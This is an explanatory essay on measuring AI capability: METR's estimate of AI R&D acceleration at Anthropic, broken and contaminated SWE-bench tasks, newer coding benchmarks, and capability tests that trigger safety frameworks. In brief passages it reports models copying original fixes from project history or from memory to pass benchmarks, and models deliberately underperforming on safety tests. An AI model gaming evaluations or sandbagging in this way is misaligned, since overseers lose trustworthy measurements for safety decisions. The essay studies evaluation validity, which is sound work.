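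### Forecasting from research speed instead

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, every author expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, rather than a new time-horizon measurement.

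The chart was of little use to them that week. Its newest point dated from May, its readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November suite was still ten days away. It also covers public models, while companies do their research with stronger, unreleased ones. More importantly, forecasts that extend a trend in horizons depend on an assumption about how much AI will speed up its own development. A measured speed-up provides direct evidence about that assumption, to which the AI Futures model is most sensitive.

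METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Between August and October, a small METR team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

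Progress forecast to take 36 months at the old pace would take about 28 at 1.3 times that pace, 18 at twice and 12 at three times. If better models raise the speed again, the wait shortens further, though forecasters disagree about how much. Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Many people moved their forecasts earlier because of the result, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), considered it already obvious. He remarked that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only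 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The assessment avoids some weaknesses of the time horizon but still depends on benchmarks. Its main public figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration would be an artefact.

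The ratio also depends on the scale having equal units, so Lewis's objection applies here too. Stretching the whole AECI scale evenly would leave the figure of 1.9 unchanged, but stretching only the upper end would change it. Time horizons are measured in hours, which people can compare with real work. The AECI has no such external unit, so a reader cannot tell what more a model can do when its score rises by one point.

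Showing that AI caused scores to rise faster requires separate evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Much of the evidence for these judgements is secret, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR's researchers saw that evidence and still described much of it as open to several plausible interpretations.

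The qualifications were quickly dropped, as they had been with the time horizon. On the day METR published the assessment, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and two weeks later the results of its own judgement tasks gave reason to doubt that other abilities were improving at the same rate.

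## SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Much of the recent acceleration in AI has been in programming. For about a year and a half, the usual measure of a model's programming ability was its score on SWE-bench Verified (SWE stands for software engineering), a set of 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 with the team behind an earlier one, SWE-bench. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

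### From a bug report to a score

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report problems by posting "issues". To solve one, a programmer proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The programmer usually adds small programs that test the fix.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks, each based on a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects. A model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The scoring software runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and should keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

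This makes the tasks realistic and easy to score. But the programmer who fixed the issue wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The tests can therefore fail a patch that solves the problem in a different way.

### What the 2024 review checked

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, so scores would underestimate what models could do. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on the severity of two defects: an issue too vague to work from, and tests that would reject valid fixes. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them rated either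 defect 2 or higher, or reported another major problem.

The review removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as possible and drew the rest at random to reach 500. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the old one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

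Both defects make a test unfair to a capable model. The developers who reviewed the tasks had no rating for the opposite error, a test so weak that a wrong patch passes, and could report it only in a box for other comments. They also did not judge whether a project would accept a patch that passed. OpenAI itself warned that the tasks had probably appeared in models' training data, since the code was public. The tasks were also short. The reviewers thought an experienced developer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of them and over an hour for only 45.

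The review therefore supported the limited claim that a good programmer could solve most of these tasks from the description given. That was the right thing to check first for a company worried about overlooking a dangerous ability. The review gave much weaker support for treating a high score as evidence that a model could do a programmer's job.

### What people did with the scores

AI companies soon quoted the score whenever they launched a leading model, but they didn't always run the same tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. It calculated that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably by far less.

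The software around the model, called a scaffold, could matter much more. It lets the model read files, run commands and see the results. OpenAI noted that on an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Anyone who ranked two models by the scores their makers announced was therefore partly comparing scaffolds.

OpenAI also used the benchmark to track and forecast how well its models could work unaided, as one of several tests for a risk level in the Preparedness Framework. It cautioned that the tasks covered only a narrow part of that risk. Outside forecasters read the scores as points on a trend. *How good is Mythos?*, for example, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, the successor test, but warned that the model might have memorised some answers.

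### A ceiling near 84%

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either models had stopped improving at this kind of work or the remaining tasks were flawed. To find out, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

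OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict because they required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One example of overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show what type of data each part of the program expects. The programmer who originally solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model fixes the diagrams but gives its function a different name, its solution fails with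 an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

About 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) were flawed, or 16.4% of the 500-task benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading model, at 80.9%, was already solving about 404 tasks, so it could solve only about 14 more. By this estimate, the benchmark was close to saturation, although the chart seemed to leave almost 20 points for improvement.

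The 84% figure is only a rough ceiling. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and some are only difficult, because a model can guess the name a test expects from the project's conventions. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Those would rarely include tasks whose tests are too weak to catch a wrong patch, since models pass such tests easily. The other 362 tasks may therefore contain flaws that raise scores. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contained errors, and its page on the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

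Models soon went well past 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, and by June its successor Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the companies' documents. A score of 93.9% is about 470 tasks, so even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 tasks without a known flaw, it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed ones. Perhaps the engineers had judged some tasks too harshly, the model was very good at guessing what the tests required, or it remembered the answers.

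### Answers from memory

OpenAI first suspected that its models had memorized answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the widely used website-building toolkit Django, had tests that required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

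OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the original fix and 15 turns to draw it out. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to pass tasks that were in their training data.

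Contamination and strict tests make each other worse, because a strict test demands a detail that the issue leaves out, and a model that has read the original fix can supply it. Near the ceiling, a model can therefore gain points by remembering the original fixes that it could not gain by programming better. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. But it published no count of memorised tasks, so its evidence doesn't show how many points any model gained from memory.

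Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorisation affected Mythos Preview's scores. Its testers had a Claude model compare each patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the patch was memorised, based on signs such as code identical to the fix where other approaches existed. They then removed the suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores. Their reference setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark they examined, and it reduced Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on the full SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and pointed to similar gains on private tests that no model could have seen.

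This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was the better of the two at programming, but weaker evidence about the score itself. The screening depends largely on copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that had memorised only a function's name and wrote the rest itself. Anthropic's results also suggested that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks, because its score held steady when the testers put the suspicious tasks back, while the older models' scores fell.

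Not knowing the ceiling is a serious problem for a forecaster. A forecaster might convert the two models' scores into time horizons with METR's curve, taking b as 1 and treating all the tasks as equally long. The horizon is then proportional to the odds of success. The odds rise from 4.2 at Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to 15.4 at 93.9%, so the horizon grows 3.7 times. If 4% of the tasks are impossible to pass, the forecaster should measure both scores against 96% instead of 100%, and the horizon grows 8.4 times. Which answer is right depends on a few faulty tasks that nobody has counted exactly.

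### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a patch that passes fair tests without cheating may be of little use to the project. In March 2026 METR measured this by asking maintainers whether they would merge patches written by AI. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed patches for 95 issues, about a fifth of the benchmark.

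The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

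Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automatic scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or, in the maintainers' judgement, didn't fix the problem. Maintainers found that more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to fix the problem. The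 later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

METR also compared how fast the two measures rose. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster. This is too little evidence for a forecaster to assume that the gap will widen or that it will stay the same.

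The 31 patches that had failed the tests are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a good patch for only one. If strict tests were rejecting valid work as often as OpenAI's engineers thought, the maintainers should have found more good patches. But the sample is small, and the two groups judged different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch. If a test rejected a correct but clumsy patch, OpenAI's engineers would count that as a wrongful failure, but METR's maintainers would not.

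METR cautioned that its study doesn't show that models are incapable of writing acceptable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a review. METR thought that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The conditions were also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old, maintainers could have recognised the human patches, and they didn't have the automatic checks that usually accompany a review. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the models' patches easier to accept. It used a single scaffold and no model newer than Sonnet 4.5. METR still considered benchmarks useful for comparing models and objected only to the naive reading of a score, in which 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model can deal with 60% of real issues.

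### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro*, a test from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed it to correct two faults of the older benchmark. The first was that the older tasks were too easy, since 161 of the 500 needed a change of only one or two lines. The new tasks required changes to an average of 107 lines across four files. The second fault was contamination. For the public tasks, the researchers chose projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code.

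The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale AI keeps another 858 private to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones, and the remaining 276 are commercial tasks drawn from start-ups' private code. Reviewers added requirements to each task, including the names its tests rely on, and removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of company code, though models' greater familiarity with public code would have the same effect.

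OpenAI recommended the new benchmark mainly on evidence about contamination. The same questioning by GPT-5 had found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had recited a complete fix. OpenAI had not yet given the new tasks the kind of review that had exposed the flaws in the old ones. Other organisations were also switching. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to the new test, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives "ground AI safety discussions" as one of the reasons. The new benchmark was now used for the same purposes as the old one, including in launch announcements.

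OpenAI reports that scores on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from changes in how people ran the test, because Deng and colleagues list a best score of 43.6% for models from 2025. The increase from 43.6% would still be about 37 points.

In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models taking SWE-bench Pro had found the original fix in the project's version history and copied it. After the replacement, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The benchmark was better supported for ranking models than for any other use, but here the ranking depended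 on which test the firm included.

OpenAI published an audit in July. Software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each of these in detail, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Many of the faults were familiar, such as strict tests and missing requirements. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

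### What a score above 70% means

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, because only 70% of the tasks are sound. Some broken tasks have tests that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The table shows what a score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks, implies under each count.

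| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score from passing every sound task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Score from also passing every task with weak tests | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Possible success rate on sound tasks at 80.3% | 73% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

Weak tests alone can't account for the score, because a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would still score below 77%. The model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least 26 tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', in which the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. It might have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, memorized them in training or found them in the project's history. The auditors may also have marked some tasks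 as flawed that a careful programmer can solve.

The last row of the table matters most for judging how capable the model is. A model that scores 80.3% could have solved every sound task or failed almost a third of them. A strong model may well have written a complete fix even where the test was too weak to require one, but someone would have to read the patches to find out. A company that used the score to trigger safeguards would face the same uncertainty, and OpenAI gave its own safety decisions as one reason the tests it tracks need to be valid.

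### What developers have reported since

In July, OpenAI called for new tests written from scratch by experienced developers but named no replacement. Other companies kept using SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a scientific model, includes a SWE-bench Pro score, but the model's developers altered the test files so that the model couldn't find answers in the project's history.

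Anthropic also continued to report SWE-bench Pro in September, but no longer included SWE-bench Verified in its summary of results. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports SWE-bench Pro scores of 81.2% for that model, 80% for Fable 5 and 79.2% for Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets difficult engineering problems to solve through a command line, the same three models scored 56%, 42% and 52%. Their SWE-bench Pro scores are within two points of each other, so that benchmark is close to saturated even at 81%.

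The newer benchmarks have some of the same faults. DeepSWE's tasks are original, which should prevent contamination, but Anthropic found that its hidden tests often fit only one reference solution. The tests failed some of Fable 5.1's patches for being more thorough than the task required, such as by validating user input.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, using projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria for whether a patch is fit to merge. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as fixing every instance of a fault. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 80% of the second version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the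 fix the project merged. SWE-bench had treated the merged fix as the correct answer.

When version 2.0 launched in October, the top score was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. The new version separates some models more widely than the previous one did. Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were 10 points apart on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0. That makes version 2.0 better for comparing models, at least until they improve. It applies maintainers' written criteria through automatic tests and AI graders, and a separate study would be needed to determine whether the resulting grades agree with new decisions by maintainers.

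Companies have begun to quote FrontierCode in place of the older tests. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports the coding results from Anthropic's November launch. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long tasks. On FrontierCode, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, but Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at its second-highest setting. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, and Anthropic had seen the same pattern in Fable 5.1 on the earlier version of the benchmark. Fable 5.1's score fell because of a rule that fails any patch that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is correct and helpful. With more effort, the model solved more of the tasks but also made more small improvements that nobody had requested. The lower score is useful to a maintainer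 who wants to merge a patch without editing it, but a forecaster who took it as a measure of capability would wrongly conclude that extra effort had made the model less capable.

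## Capability tests as triggers for companies' safety measures

OpenAI wanted a cleaned-up SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, one of several frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, AI companies state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also published frameworks. The aim is to decide how to respond before a company has a valuable model waiting for release and reasons to be less cautious.

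### From a written capability to a safeguard

A framework starts with a capability described in words, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testing this directly would require someone to make the weapon, so the company tests things that are safer and easier to measure. Its staff then decide from the results whether the model has the capability. If they decide it does, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

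*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies choose the tests. The easiest check is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company already considers safe, the company may need no further tests. For a stronger model, testers look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe attackers lack and would need AI to supply. If the model can supply every such skill, testers can simulate part of an attack. They ask beginners to carry out a harmless version of the steps, give only some of them the model, and compare how many succeed with and without it. Researchers call the improvement from having the model "uplift".

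### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

British driving examiners begin by asking the learner to read a number plate from 20 metres away. A learner who can't read it can't drive safely, so the examiner needs no further evidence. If the learner can read it, the examiner still has to watch them drive, because good eyesight doesn't rule out terrible driving.

Most of the tests behind safety frameworks are rule-out tests. They set the model a task that is easier than the dangerous one and that any dangerous model should be able to do. If the model fails, testers can rule the danger out, provided that the model was trying and that an attacker would need the skill. Models sometimes refuse to answer or deliberately underperform, so testers have to check for both. A rule-in test is so close to the dangerous task that a model could hardly pass without having the capability.

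Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It gives the model an easy test that 98% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises to 27%, which justifies more testing but isn't conclusive. A year later, models have improved so much that 97% of harmless ones pass too. The test is now saturated. A pass leaves the chance at about 10%, and models rarely fail, so the company rarely gets the reassurance that a failure used to provide.

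Now suppose the company has a much harder test, which 60% of dangerous models pass but only 1% of harmless ones do. A pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 87%. If every new model eventually passes because they all have the capability, the test can no longer rank them. But a pass is still a good reason to add safeguards, so saturation makes only the rule-out test useless.

Writing harder rule-out questions can help, but only until the questions are about as hard as the dangerous task. At that point a dangerous model might fail them, so a failure is no longer good evidence that a model is safe.

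### Virology questions and the decision of May 2025

Companies have relied on such tests most visibly in biology. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find through a web search. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks AI scores, reports 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279, of which 172 require images.

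The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives experts' score on the VCT questions without images as 21.1%. TakeOverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two figures may not cover the same questions, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* also reports that Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them within a year.

The low expert score makes it harder to use the test to rule out danger. Virologists can get four out of five questions wrong and still work in the field, so a model that scored 20% might have as much knowledge as a working virologist. A high score is easier to interpret. It shows that the model has extensive knowledge of how to fix experiments, including knowledge that most specialists lack. Epoch AI considers benchmarks like the VCT the only biology tests in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because sample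 questions are usually available. Companies publish too little about their other tests for anyone to tell what a result means.

In 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), and every Claude model until then had needed only ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the next level, which makes models harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. The company started preparing these protections before it had a model that needed them. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model was over the threshold. It could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

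Question-answering was one part of the evidence. Anthropic tested the model on virology questions with images, knowledge relevant to bioweapons and longer written virology tasks, and had experts try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also ran a small trial in which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven AI companies that July and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

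*Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. The uplift was 2.53 times, just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, reached only 1.7 times. But with those margins, the ratio for Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The trial therefore could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the limit, and Anthropic treated a result this close as a failure to rule out the danger.

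Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted "to bias towards caution" and was not claiming to know that the model was risky. The policy let Anthropic apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

### Novices in a real laboratory

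A few weeks later, researchers began to test whether this kind of knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They worked alone, received no instruction except in safety and the use of AI, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

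The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their safety filters, including Claude Opus 4, which had just triggered Anthropic's safety measures. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial came close to directly testing what those scores mean for a beginner.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended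 to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on beginners' success, but poor evidence that they had no effect.

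How participants used the models helps explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write VCT questions in technical language, and each question already contains the relevant details. In the laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, know what to ask and recognise a bad answer. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used the models most did no better at the one task with enough successes to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

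In Kane's interpretation/use argument, the VCT supports the step from a model's answers to its knowledge of practical virology. The laboratory trial concerns the next step, from a knowledgeable model to a more capable beginner, and suggests that this step was much weaker in 2025 than the scores implied. Neither study covers the further step to an attack. The trial's researchers supplied a laboratory and materials and had people do the tasks separately, which made the work easier than starting from nothing. More practised users, later models or better software could provide more help than the trial found, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

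The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's decision in May was wrong, because the decision required only a reasonable doubt about safety, and an upper limit of 2.62 leaves some doubt. But the trial is evidence against assuming that a model that beats expert virologists can turn a beginner into a virologist.

### Asking the staff instead

Tests of automated AI research became inadequate sooner. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It tested models on engineering problems, such as making a program run faster, and set scores in advance below which it could rule the capability out. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores in November 2025, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model could replace a researcher. The tests covered short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher also has to stay on track for weeks, collaborate and judge what matters.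 The company therefore asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could do the whole job, and none believed it could.

That was a sensible reading of a saturated rule-out test, because a pass had never been evidence that a model could do the job. But it left Anthropic without a test, and for the next model, Opus 4.6, the main evidence was a survey of its employees. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent, and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final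 count of employees answering yes was zero out of 16.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the design of the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it. Respondents could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. One of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question. METR had also found in earlier research that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work.

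METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey could not have established it.

Other critics were harsher. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, called the procedure "objectively nuts" but said there was almost no outside pressure on Anthropic or its competitors to do better. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, objected to the 50% cut-off because someone who sees a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold has not ruled it out.

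Outside testers also ran short of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from the model's developer, Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

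Anthropic has also tried to build a test that isn't saturated. In CoBench, a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased internal model. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would reach 85%, so the lower scores give some basis for ruling the capability out. But the 85% threshold is a judgement, and diagnosing a known problem is only part of research.

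### Precaution and discretion

The best defence of these triggers is that a test doesn't have to be accurate if it errs on the side of caution. A smoke alarm is worth having even if burnt toast sets it off. If safeguards would prevent a loss 100 times as large as their cost, a company should add them whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A cut-off of 50%, like the one in Anthropic's survey, makes sense only if the loss is no more than twice the cost of preventing it.

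By this standard, the decision of May 2025 looks sound. Anthropic had weak evidence of danger, but the safeguards were manageable and it could withdraw them later. It applied similar reasoning to AI research in Opus 4.5's system card. It committed to writing the required analysis of sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than argue about whether each one had just crossed the threshold.

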